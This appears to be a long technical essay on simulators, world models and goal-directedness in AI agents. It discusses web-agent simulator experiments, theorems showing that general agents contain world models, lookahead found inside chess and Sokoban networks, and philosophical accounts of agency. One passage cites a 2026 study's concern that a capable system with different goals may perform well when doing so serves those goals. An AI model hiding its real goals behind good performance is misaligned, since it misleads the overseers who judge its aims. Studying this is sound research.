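The small differences in the optional condition are weak evidence about the simulator's effect. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only 0.3% of its attempts at finding an object, yet 15.3% of its attempts went from failure to success when the simulator was available, and 15.7% went from success to failure. Almost none of these changes can have come from using the simulator, so they must reflect the different instructions or ordinary variation between runs. Qian and colleagues ran each task only once per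 condition.

This also weakens their analysis of what went wrong. They had GPT-4o compare an agent's attempts with and without the simulator and name the main reason for each change, but some of those changes would probably have happened anyway. The most common problems included repeating the same actions in a loop, planning too much and misreading the simulated images. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 82% of the 60 attempts they examined. Agents that called the simulator more often also failed more often, although hard tasks could cause both.

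The drop under compulsory simulator use is large, but part of it may come from the experiment's turn limit. Each attempt ended after 15 turns, and a simulation used up a turn, as a real move did. When GPT-4o-mini had to simulate, it used about 12 of its 14 turns on simulations, leaving roughly two for acting, and its success rate fell from 27% to 4%. GPT-5 still had about seven turns for acting, close to its average of 7.7 without a simulator, so the limit probably explains less of its fall from 47% to 38%.

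GPT-5 did benefit on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89% with the optional simulator and 91% with the compulsory one. A single simulation there can show, for example, whether a move leads into a hole. In Sokoban, an agent has to compare long sequences of pushes, and no model solved more than 14% of the puzzles in any condition. Qian and colleagues observe that agents tend to use the simulator to confirm a single guess and seldom to compare alternatives. They recommend simulating several candidates and comparing the results, as a tree search does automatically on a larger scale.

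The tests did not include Gemini or Claude models, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. Newer models may use a simulator better, particularly if their training rewards them for doing so.

### Accuracy, search and judgment

The four kinds of simulator differ in accuracy, in cost and in who judges whether a simulated outcome is good:

| Simulator | Accuracy of next states | Main cost | Judge during planning |
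|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable website | Exact for the researchers' own copy | Up to 20 times as many model calls, plus resets | GPT-4o |
| Language model | About 99% per step in simple text games, lower over long procedures | A model call for each predicted step | Usually a language model |
| Generated code | 99.9% to 100% in games without hidden information, 75% in gin rummy | A few model calls to write it, then ordinary computing | The code's own scoring rules |
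| Cloned environment as a tool | Exact | A turn for each simulation | The agent itself |

Language-model agents performed better on web tasks and Connect Four when software ran a systematic search on an accurate simulator. This supports the idea that lacking a simulator limits these agents, but some of the gain may have come from the search procedure, which they received along with the simulator.

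The simulator in Qian and colleagues' experiment was exact, so inaccurate predictions can't explain the missing gains. The most likely explanation is the agents' limited ability to use the simulator, although the turn limit makes it unclear how large that problem was. MuZero agents had a similar problem with their value estimates, and most improved very little when Hamrick and colleagues gave them exact simulators. By contrast, the gin rummy agent had a systematic search but no usable simulator.

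Koh and colleagues' results show roughly what limits planning on web tasks. On their subset of 200 tasks, search with GPT-4o as judge raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and replacing GPT-4o with the benchmark's checking program added another 6.5. The search already used exact next states, so a more accurate simulator would not have helped with the 56.5% of tasks that remained unsolved. Better action suggestions, a deeper search or a judge that also recognised partial progress might have solved some of them.

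These studies used different tasks and different language models, so comparing their results can't show how much of the difference comes from the search. A direct test would use Qian and colleagues' four tasks and, on each one, give an exact simulator to both the agent and a search program that uses the agent's suggestions. Both would get the same number of simulations and, unlike in the original experiment, the same number of real moves.

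## Whether an agent without a simulator must contain one

An agent that acts well without a simulator may have built one inside its network. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't have to, because the world is its own best model and an agent can simply act, look and act again. The web agent that rebooked a flight worked in roughly this way. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for agents that can pursue many different goals, proving in *General agents need world models* that the behaviour of such an agent contains a model of its environment. The latest version is titled *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which describes the theorem better because the proof shows that the information is there but not that the agent uses it.

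### What the theorem says

The environment is a Markov decision process without the reward. Richens and colleagues assume that it has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

A simple goal is a set of states the agent must reach or actions it must take, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence is several simple goals in a fixed order, and a compound goal gives the agent a choice of sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

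A goal-conditioned agent is a policy $\pi$ that takes a goal $\psi$ and the history so far, and returns an action. Its failure rate $\delta$ compares it with the best possible policy. Let $q_\pi(\psi)$ be the probability that the agent achieves the goal, and $q^*(\psi)$ the highest probability that any policy could reach from the same starting state. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent must satisfy

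$$q_\pi(\psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,q^*(\psi)$$

If the best policy would complete the repair 90% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must complete it at least 72% of the time.

The theorem states that for $n > 1$ the policy of such an agent fully determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, the chance that a particular action leads from one particular state to another. The error satisfies

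$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

The model therefore becomes more accurate as the agent fails less or handles deeper goals.

### Reading a probability off a choice

Suppose a robot in a hallway pushes a stiff door, and each push gets it into the kitchen with probability 0.3. We don't know this number, but we know that the robot is good at achieving its goals. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

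- switch on a green light, then push the door ten times and get into the kitchen at most $k$ times
- switch on a red light, then push the door ten times and get in more than $k$ times.

The robot walks back to the hallway after each success. The lights do nothing except commit it to one of the two bets. Its chances follow from the binomial distribution:

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes (green) | More than $k$ successes (red) | Better bet |
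|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

For each value of $k$, we check which light the robot would switch on first, which doesn't require anyone to push the door. An optimal robot's choice changes from red to green at $k = 3$, so we estimate the probability as 3/10.

A less capable robot gives a less precise estimate. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may choose the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. The bets are that close at $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ but not at 1 or 4, so the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A goal with ten pushes has depth 21 (one for the light and two for each push), for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.20. With 1,000 pushes, the bound falls to 0.02.

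Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model. The proof requires the agent to do well only on this family of goals, not on every goal of the same depth.

The bound limits the absolute error, so it is a weak constraint for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ and 100 attempts has a bound of about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. A rule that rarely comes up can still decide many serious games, as the missing tiebreak in the generated game code showed.

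### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents at each of several amounts of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then recovered the transition probabilities with a simpler set of questions, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table shows the average error for three amounts of training.

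| Maximum goal depth in the questions | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The procedure still worked, which suggests that good average performance may be enough.

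Deeper questions barely helped with the agents that had trained for 500 steps, probably because those agents had learned little. The environment has 100 pairs of states and actions, so 500 steps provide about five observations of each. If the five possible outcomes are about equally likely, an estimate of an outcome's probability is typically off by about 0.14 with five observations and about 0.03 with 100. These figures are close to the errors in the bottom row, so the questions seem to have recovered roughly what the agents had learned.

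However, the agents had explicit models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, although the recovery procedure used only the agent's choices. The experiment shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent that has one, but it doesn't test the theorem's more surprising implication, that an agent trained without a model ends up with one.

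### Agents with a single goal or only immediate goals

AlphaZero's network takes a position as input but no goal, so we can't offer it the choice the robot faced. Chess also breaks one of the assumptions because captured pieces never return, unless we count the start of a new game as a transition. The full program contains a model, but only because its designers gave it the rules of chess.

How much an agent with one goal must know is the subject of *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026). It considers someone who knows nothing about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions (here $n$ is no longer a depth) and then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. This person gains exactly

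$$I = n \log m$$

bits of information, whatever the reward function, provided that it does not reward all states equally. There are $m^n$ policies that choose one action in each state, and each of them is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore picks out one share in $m^n$.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about one-fortieth of a bit for each. We can't apply the formula directly to chess, where transitions are far from random and no known policy is optimal, but it shows why an agent needs much less than a full model to pursue a single goal. MuZero's value-equivalent model can similarly leave out whatever doesn't affect the score.

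Immediate goals require even less. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, that if an agent's goals must all come true at the next step, its policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability, even if the agent is optimal. To get into the kitchen now, the robot only needs to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. It would push if pushing had a 30% chance and pulling 10%, and also if the chances were 90% and 80%.

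This exception doesn't cover web agents that choose one click at a time. The theorem depends on the goals an agent can achieve, and a goal like rebooking a flight takes several steps however the agent chooses each one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Language-model agents often choose actions partly at random and rarely see the full state of their environment. The first theorem does not cover these cases, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both.

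An agent that chooses at random must have a failure rate below one half. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between the green and red lights will choose the better bet half the time. It therefore always has at least half the best possible chance of success, without knowing anything about the door. For agents with $\delta < 1/2$, the error after $N$ attempts is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

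For the stiff door, with ten pushes and $\delta = 0.2$, this bound is about 0.37, compared with 0.16 for a robot that never chooses at random.

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the robot can't tell the hallway from the kitchen. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so after switching on a light the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and it may never notice that it has achieved the goal. The robot only has to get its first choice right, and for that it needs to know the odds.

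This result depends on the agent's goals referring to the true state of the world. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

A passenger who asks for a flight that lands before 6 p.m. cares when the plane actually lands, not what the confirmation page says, so the goal refers to the true state. But the airline's website violates other assumptions, because its behaviour changes over time and a payment may be irreversible. And no one has shown that a language-model agent meets the required failure rate on such a site.

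Even so, WebDreamer's predictions of what a click will do are more direct evidence that language models contain partial models of websites. The theorem would be more useful for an agent that can't put its predictions into words.

### Uneven competence

Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with any failure rate below 1 must have an arbitrarily accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this condition is hard to meet for agents that choose each action from the goal and the current state alone. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

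This is plausible because small shortfalls compound over many sub-goals, as one-step errors do in a learned model. The original theorem still holds at any fixed depth, but we can't assume a real agent's failure rate will stay the same as the depth grows.

Lu and colleagues also object that a uniform standard treats every weakness alike. On a shopping site, success often depends on a few steps, such as logging in, choosing the right version of an item and submitting the order. An agent may understand these perfectly and know nothing about the rest of the site. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is $\delta < 1/2$, the error is at most

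$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 10$, the new bound is 0.06, compared with 0.22 from the original theorem. The original bound is tighter for very deep goals, because the second term of the new bound does not shrink as $n$ grows. At $n = 10{,}000$, the new bound is 0.012 and the original is 0.007.

However, the evaluator has to supply the true transition probability, and the algorithm checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. The test can therefore certify that an agent understands a step the evaluator already knows, but not reveal how an unfamiliar website works.

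### A model in the behaviour and a model in use

None of these results shows that an agent consults a model when it chooses. Suppose a table lists the robot's best first action for every pair of bets, along with directions for carrying out each bet. A robot that only looks up entries in this table would satisfy the theorem, and we could recover the probability of 0.3 from its choices, even though nothing in the robot would predict what happens when it pushes the door.

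Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem does not distinguish between a table, a network that has memorised good responses and a program that searches, since all three could have the same policy. It guarantees that someone who knows the agent's goals can build a simulator from the agent's answers.

An agent may have a good model but plan badly with it, so that its choices reveal little about the model. If an agent acts almost optimally according to a mistaken model, a procedure that infers the model from its choices recovers the mistaken one.

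The table would be impractically large in any interesting environment, and a network of limited size might learn the transitions and compute its choices from them more easily than it could store the table. This conjecture is reasonable, but testing it requires examining the network's internals.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

A chess network that plays well without search might recognise patterns that usually go with good moves, or it might work out part of the continuation internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports evidence of internal lookahead in Leela's policy network. The study used tactical puzzles that the network solves, each with a single best line of play and hard to judge without considering later moves.

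The main intervention was activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a puzzle and on an altered version of it, then copies the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original one. If the network becomes much less likely to choose the right move, it was using the information stored at that square. The usual measure is the fall in the log-odds of the right move. For instance, if the move's probability drops from 80% to 50%, its log-odds fall by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

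Patching had unusually large effects at the squares to which pieces would move later in the best line. Jenner and colleagues also disabled individual attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. A network that merely reacted to the current position would not be expected to depend on the destination of a future move.

They did not work out Leela's algorithm, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives, as a tree search does. Because of how they chose the puzzles, the results also don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

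Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and evidence that it considers several possible sequences of moves. How far ahead it looks and what it considers vary greatly between positions.

The network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network loses a correct solution. It concludes that the lookahead still works in these puzzles but that learned priors override it. A researcher who saw only the final move could easily conclude that the network had not looked ahead.

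### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Leela's network learned from games played with tree search, so it could have picked up lookahead by imitating the results. DRC, an agent Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, had no search to imitate. It is a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory from one step to the next, and it learns Sokoban from rewards. It runs no tree search, and its designers built no component to predict the next state.

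In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside DRC. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect particular concepts in the network's internal activity, such as which way the agent will push a box several moves later. They used the probes to follow how plans formed.

A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans they had found in the network's internal activity, and this changed what the agent did. This result connects a representation of the future to the choice of action, which the theorem does not do.

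The plans appeared during training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. A fixed table of responses would not benefit from extra computation. The planning process closely resembled bidirectional search, which extends paths forward from the start and backward from the goal until they meet, except that the network worked on many parts of the plan at once.

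DRC's only kind of goal is to solve the puzzle, so the theorem doesn't imply that it contains a full model of Sokoban. It learned to plan anyway, probably because one careless push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable. Jenner and colleagues similarly suggest that chess may favour lookahead more than other domains do, and they warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models. Both networks also learned in closed games with exact rules, where they could practise the same kinds of decision millions of times.

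## Whether the simulator or the agent supplies the goal-directedness

The case for crediting the simulator runs as follows:

1. AlphaZero looks goal-directed because it finds long routes to a win.
2. It finds them by lookahead.
3. Lookahead needs a simulator, and AlphaZero's designers supplied one whose scoring already contains the goal.
4. Much of the apparent goal-directedness therefore belongs to the simulator.

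The conclusion could be false even if all three premises were true, because the premises state only the causal claim and the conclusion is the attributive one.

### Simon's ant

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, made a similar argument about an ant. In *The Psychology of Thinking* (1981), he describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. It climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Simon imagines that a friend shown a sketch of this irregular path might take it for the track of a skier on a rocky slope or of a boat sailing upwind among islands. He attributes the path's complexity to the surface of the beach rather than to the ant. A machine of the ant's size, with a few simple rules for slopes and obstacles, might take much the same path.

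Simon treated this as a hypothesis that could be tested by checking whether a few simple properties of the ant account for its behaviour on a given beach. AlphaZero fits the hypothesis fairly well. The same short selection rule drives its search in chess, shogi and Go, and its play differs because the games differ. Much of the complexity of a long chess combination comes from the rules of chess, just as the ant's detours come from the pebbles.

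But the beach explains only the shape of the path. Simon notes that the path also has a sense of direction, and that another small creature might follow a similar one if its home were in the same place. A creature that lived elsewhere would take a different course across the same dunes. In chess, the simulator contains something like the home, because its scoring function defines which final positions are wins. That doesn't make the simulator a player, though. The OpenSpiel library contains the scoring rules of many games, but those rules don't choose moves in pursuit of a win.

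When Simon extended his hypothesis from ants to people, he counted a person's memory as part of the environment. If we treat AlphaZero the same way, the network's weights belong to the environment along with the rules, and the agent is little more than the search procedure. The agent would then get little of the credit, and the simulator would share the rest with the network. The same would be true of a human grandmaster, since everything she has learned about chess would count as environment.

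### Selection and control

The distinction in Abram Demski's 2019 essay *Selection vs Control* supports the argument more directly. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each one, and is judged only on its final choice. An algorithm that tries many settings for a neural network and outputs the best is an example. A control process can follow only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for instance, uses its sensors to steer but can't try many routes and then choose the one that hits.

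A real game of chess is a control problem because the player can't take back a move. The simulator lets AlphaZero try moves on copies of the game and then discard the copies, which turns part of the problem into selection. Demski regards search inside a controller as the best known way to build very powerful controllers. He also says that as the resources needed to evaluate an option grow towards infinity, the process can no longer test options before committing to one, so only control remains. The agent on the airline's live website is close to that limit.

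At the opposite limit, trying options takes so little computation that a program can check them all, as in noughts and crosses. AlphaZero falls between the two limits. It can try only a tiny share of the possible lines in chess, so it has to choose what to try next. Demski points out that this choice is itself a control problem, because each evaluation uses computing time that the search can't recover. AlphaZero chooses using its network's priors and values, which the simulator doesn't provide, so part of the steering happens inside the search.

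Demski's examples also suggest that goal-directed behaviour can occur in systems that don't look ahead. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without sensing or reacting to anything. A thermostat corrects the temperature when it drifts. A plant achieves complicated results although no part of it represents a goal, and a guided missile may use formulas instead of search to predict where its target is going. A chess program searches explicitly. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before the chess program in this series. AlphaZero's raw network would fall in the middle, since it doesn't try out moves but responds sensibly to positions that weren't in its training.

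### What carries the goal during a game

Finding a long route to a win is evidence of skill as well as purpose. A beginner who badly wants to win will still miss a mate in eight moves that AlphaZero finds. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises a related safety concern that as systems become more capable, their success becomes weaker evidence of their goals, because a system with quite different goals may perform well when doing so serves those goals.

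The claim that AlphaZero finds its routes by lookahead is mostly right. AlphaGo Zero's rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055 without search, but the network alone still finds many good routes. Some of the lookahead may also happen inside the network, without an external simulator, as it seems to in Leela's.

Lookahead like AlphaZero's needs a simulator, but a simulator is not enough. MuZero's play collapsed under breadth-first search even with exact next states. AlphaZero also rarely uses the simulator's scoring for most of a game, so it is misleading to say that this scoring supplies the goal.

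In the opening, the network directs a trained AlphaZero's search more than the score in its rule code does. If the rule code were changed to score checkmate as a loss for the side that delivers it, the program would almost certainly play the same move, because its 800 simulations are very unlikely to reach the end of a game. If the sign of the network's value estimates were reversed instead, the search would start to favour positions that the original network rated as lost, and only the priors, which still point to good moves, would counteract this.

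AlphaZero's network learned its goal from the simulator's scores for finished games. After training, the goal affects play almost entirely through the network until near the end of a game. The search then reaches finished positions, so reversing the simulator's scoring directly changes the program's play.

### From needing a simulator to crediting it

An agent may need a simulator to plan, but a simulator that only predicts the results of moves doesn't give it a goal. AlphaZero's rule code also defines what counts as a win, so it does specify a goal, but the agent still has to pursue it. A taxi driver gets his destination from the passenger, and we still describe him as trying to reach it. Similarly, even if AlphaZero's designers chose its goal, that alone doesn't determine what pursues it.

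The removal experiments can't show that the simulator supplies the goal-directedness, because the same reasoning would credit the network. Suppose a program scores 0 points out of 100 with neither a simulator nor a trained network, 5 with only the simulator, 60 with only the network and 100 with both. (The numbers are invented, but their order resembles the results in chess and Go.) The simulator adds 5 points if we add it first and 40 if we add it second. The network adds 60 if we add it first and 95 if we add it second.

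| Order of adding the parts | Simulator's contribution | Network's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator first | 5 | 95 |
| Network first | 40 | 60 |
| Average of the two | 22.5 | 77.5 |

Averaging over the possible orders gives the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory. It is still a convention, and the result depends on what we count. The simulator also generated the games that trained the network, so part of the network's share could be credited to the simulator. If we remove the simulator from training as well, we lose the 60 points for the network alone.

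### Where the agent ends

The conclusion also treats the simulator and the agent as separate, although AlphaZero's rule code is part of the program. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed the parity principle as a test for such cases. Under this principle, a part of the world is part of the thinking when it does something that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head.

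One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind but only about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players press the button partly to find out whether the shape will fit. They call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to help somebody think. AlphaZero's trial moves on a copy of the board serve the same purpose. Picturing the board after a move counts as thinking when a grandmaster does it, so by the parity principle the rule code is part of AlphaZero's thinking too.

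Clark and Chalmers draw the opposite conclusion from removal. They observe that removing the external component would lower the system's competence, just as removing part of its brain would, and they take this as support for counting the component as part of the thinker. On their view, AlphaZero without its simulator is a damaged agent, and the drop in its rating is no reason to credit something other than the agent.

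Clark and Chalmers argue that a tool can be part of a mind even if its owner can put it down, as long as the owner has reliable access to it. AlphaZero's rule code easily meets this standard because it is available at every move of every game. A coding agent's sandbox meets it for some tasks. The resettable websites in Koh and colleagues' experiments are a weaker case because the agent loses them when it moves to a live site.

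However, the parity principle is about thinking, and the argument is about goals. In Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. A twin whose notebook wrongly says 51st Street walks there instead. Both men have the same desire, and the notebook supplies only a belief about where to go. Similarly, a bug in the rule code that let bishops jump over other pieces would lead AlphaZero to make wrong moves while still trying to win. Unlike the notebook, though, the rule code also contains the score, so it supplies the goal as well as information about how to reach it.

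In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that an agent has a single correct boundary. They start from four common conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on choices an observer makes. For example, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, we could count the whole network as the agent, or we could count only its last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. The optimal policy can change depending on where we draw the boundary.

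AlphaZero allows at least three boundaries:

| What counts as the agent | What a simulated move is | What the score is |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program | A step in the agent's thinking | Part of the agent |
| The search and the network | An action on something outside the agent | Feedback from outside |
| The network alone | Something that other code does with the agent's outputs | A training signal from outside |

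The simulator can contain something the agent lacks only under the second and third boundaries. The conclusion that the goal-directedness belongs to the simulator "and not to the agent" therefore depends partly on where we draw the boundary.

Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, but they also suggest that we could choose a boundary by how well it helps to predict or explain behaviour. The best boundary then depends on the purpose. It makes sense to treat the whole program as one unit when predicting how AlphaZero will play, but to treat the rule code as separate when replacing the rules of chess with those of a variant.

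### Whether MuZero earns more credit for its learned model

MuZero learned its model from play, whereas AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules. Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, offers a reason to give MuZero more credit. He rates agents on five dimensions, including goal-directedness and autonomy. A highly autonomous system relies more on what it has learned than on knowledge its designer built in. Dung argues that when much of the knowledge is built in, the designer still controls a significant part of the behaviour.

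By this standard, MuZero is more autonomous than AlphaZero. It isn't necessarily more goal-directed, because Dung rates the two properties separately. Both programs learned what counts as winning from scores that the game code returned. Similarly, a person who learned chess from a rulebook and one who worked out the rules by playing can try equally hard to win.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, places more weight on learning. He argues that a program which only plans with a model supplied by its programmer isn't an agent, because such planning involves no learning. AlphaZero's designers supplied its simulator, but on Butlin's account it can still qualify as an agent through its network, which learned its policy and values from the results of its own games. His exclusion fits the 2016 version of Stockfish much better, because people wrote both its model of chess and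 its evaluation formula.

### Four accounts and three cases

So far, the argument has relied on an intuitive sense of goal-directedness, but researchers and philosophers have offered definitions that differ on how much the simulator matters. Three cases show the differences: AlphaZero, its raw network, and a language-model agent that plans poorly but persists. The third might be an agent trying to rebook the cancelled flight. It picks a flight without reading the conditions, finds that the flight has sold out, picks another and gets an error. It never compares its options in advance, but after each setback it looks for a Saturday flight again.

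The table applies each definition to the cases. Most entries are inferences from the definitions, since few of the writers discuss these exact systems.

| What makes a system goal-directed | AlphaZero | Its raw network | The persistent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing a goal helps to predict it | Yes | Yes, but less reliably | Yes, if it keeps returning to the task |
| It uses a model to compare outcomes | Yes | Only if it looks ahead internally | Only where its reasoning predicts outcomes |
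| It learned to act for later reward | Yes | Yes, even after training ends | Depends on its training |
| It uses its capabilities toward the goal | Yes, if it searches as well as it can | Possibly just as much | Possibly fully, even if it fails |

### Prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we adopt the "intentional stance" toward a system, treating it as having beliefs and goals, whenever this helps us predict or understand what it does. Dung uses this idea for his minimal form of goal-directedness. He gives the example of a chess program, which we understand better if we suppose that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify as goal-directed in this sense, because supposing that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help us predict or understand what it does.

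Few people could predict AlphaZero's next move, but anyone who assumes that it is trying to win can predict that it will protect its king, take an undefended queen and probably beat them. These predictions don't depend on whether the rules are inside or outside the program, or on whether the program learned them. A simulator makes the predictions more reliable by preventing some of the program's mistakes. For example, Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess network sometimes switched between winning plans until the game was a draw, which would have surprised anyone who expected it to win.

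A weak version of this account is almost too easy to satisfy. Abel and colleagues note that we could describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, or a broken thermostat as having the goal of setting every room to 20 degrees. A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. The account therefore needs a standard for how useful a goal must be for prediction to count, and people may reasonably choose different standards.

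### Planning with a model

Adam Shimi considers a stricter view in *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (RL is reinforcement learning). He begins with psychology's distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. A habit is a more or less automatic response to a situation, while goal-directed behaviour depends on knowing what actions lead to and how valuable those outcomes are. A rat with a model of a maze can therefore change its route quickly when the maze changes, while a rat with only habits has to learn a new response.

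This account is the most favourable to the simulator, because AlphaZero uses one to compare outcomes, while its raw network seems to have only habits. But Rohin Shah, whose earlier writing on goal-directedness Shimi was discussing, replied that AlphaZero without its tree search still seemed fairly goal-directed to him. He sees a continuous range between habit and goal-directedness, and he places even a maze-solving program that only follows the right-hand wall somewhere on it, although the program has no apparent model of the maze.

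Another reply to Shimi distinguishes how people program a system from how we can best describe its behaviour. It is natural to call a system an agent when it is built with a model and a search, but that doesn't mean every capable agent must have these parts in its code.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the model-based view further, defining agency by the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. If "make" means building the model, MuZero fits the definition better than AlphaZero, but both fit if a system only has to use a model to work out what would happen.

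The language-model agent plans poorly, but it is less bound by habit when its goal changes than AlphaZero's raw network, which plays chess very well. If the passenger changes the request from Saturday to Sunday, the agent immediately starts looking for Sunday flights. The raw network has no input for its goal, so if the scoring changed, it would keep choosing the old winning moves until somebody retrained it.

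This flexibility doesn't prove planning either. A lookup table with entries for every goal, like the one that satisfies Richens and colleagues' theorem, would respond to the change just as quickly.

### A history of learning from consequences

Butlin looks instead at how a system came to behave as it does. He counts a system as an agent if it learned to choose its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and promote reward over a whole episode. An image classifier also learns, but it does not qualify because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture it sees next.

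Calling a policy an "agent" doesn't show whether the goal-directedness comes from the policy or the simulator. Researchers were already using the word for policies by 1995, before deep learning, and *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* points out that their choice wasn't based on finding agent-like thinking in neural networks.

AlphaZero's moves in training led to new positions, and the results of whole games shaped its weights, so it appears to meet Butlin's conditions. Its raw network also meets them. Butlin holds that a system remains an agent after training ends, because its training history still explains its outputs.

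Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, by contrast, learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations of individual moves, and its own moves had no effect on the positions it saw in training. Butlin argues that a system trained by supervised learning to mimic an agent isn't itself an agent. On his view, two networks could play exactly the same moves even though only one of them was an agent. Butlin accepts this, but anyone who thinks goal-directedness depends on what a system does now could reasonably take it as an objection to his account.

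On Butlin's account, the answer for the airline agent depends on how its language model was trained. He denies that a model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, because its predictions in training don't influence the text that comes next. If its developers then trained it on multi-step tasks and rewarded it for finishing them, it could learn to act for the sake of later results. Such training might well use a simulator, as the Qwen Team's did, even if the finished agent had none.

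In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners in general satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model can do something we might call acting for reasons. On this view, AlphaZero's network already has minimal agency, and the simulator would add a more advanced form. Dung thinks this standard for acting for reasons is too low. He sees forward search as goal-directed control and suggests that acting for reasons may also require the ability to reflect on those reasons.

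### Capability and its use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{r_{\text{actual}} - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

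Here $r_{\text{actual}}$ is the agent's average result, $r_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of acting at random, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the best average result the agent could get by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means the agent does no better than acting at random.

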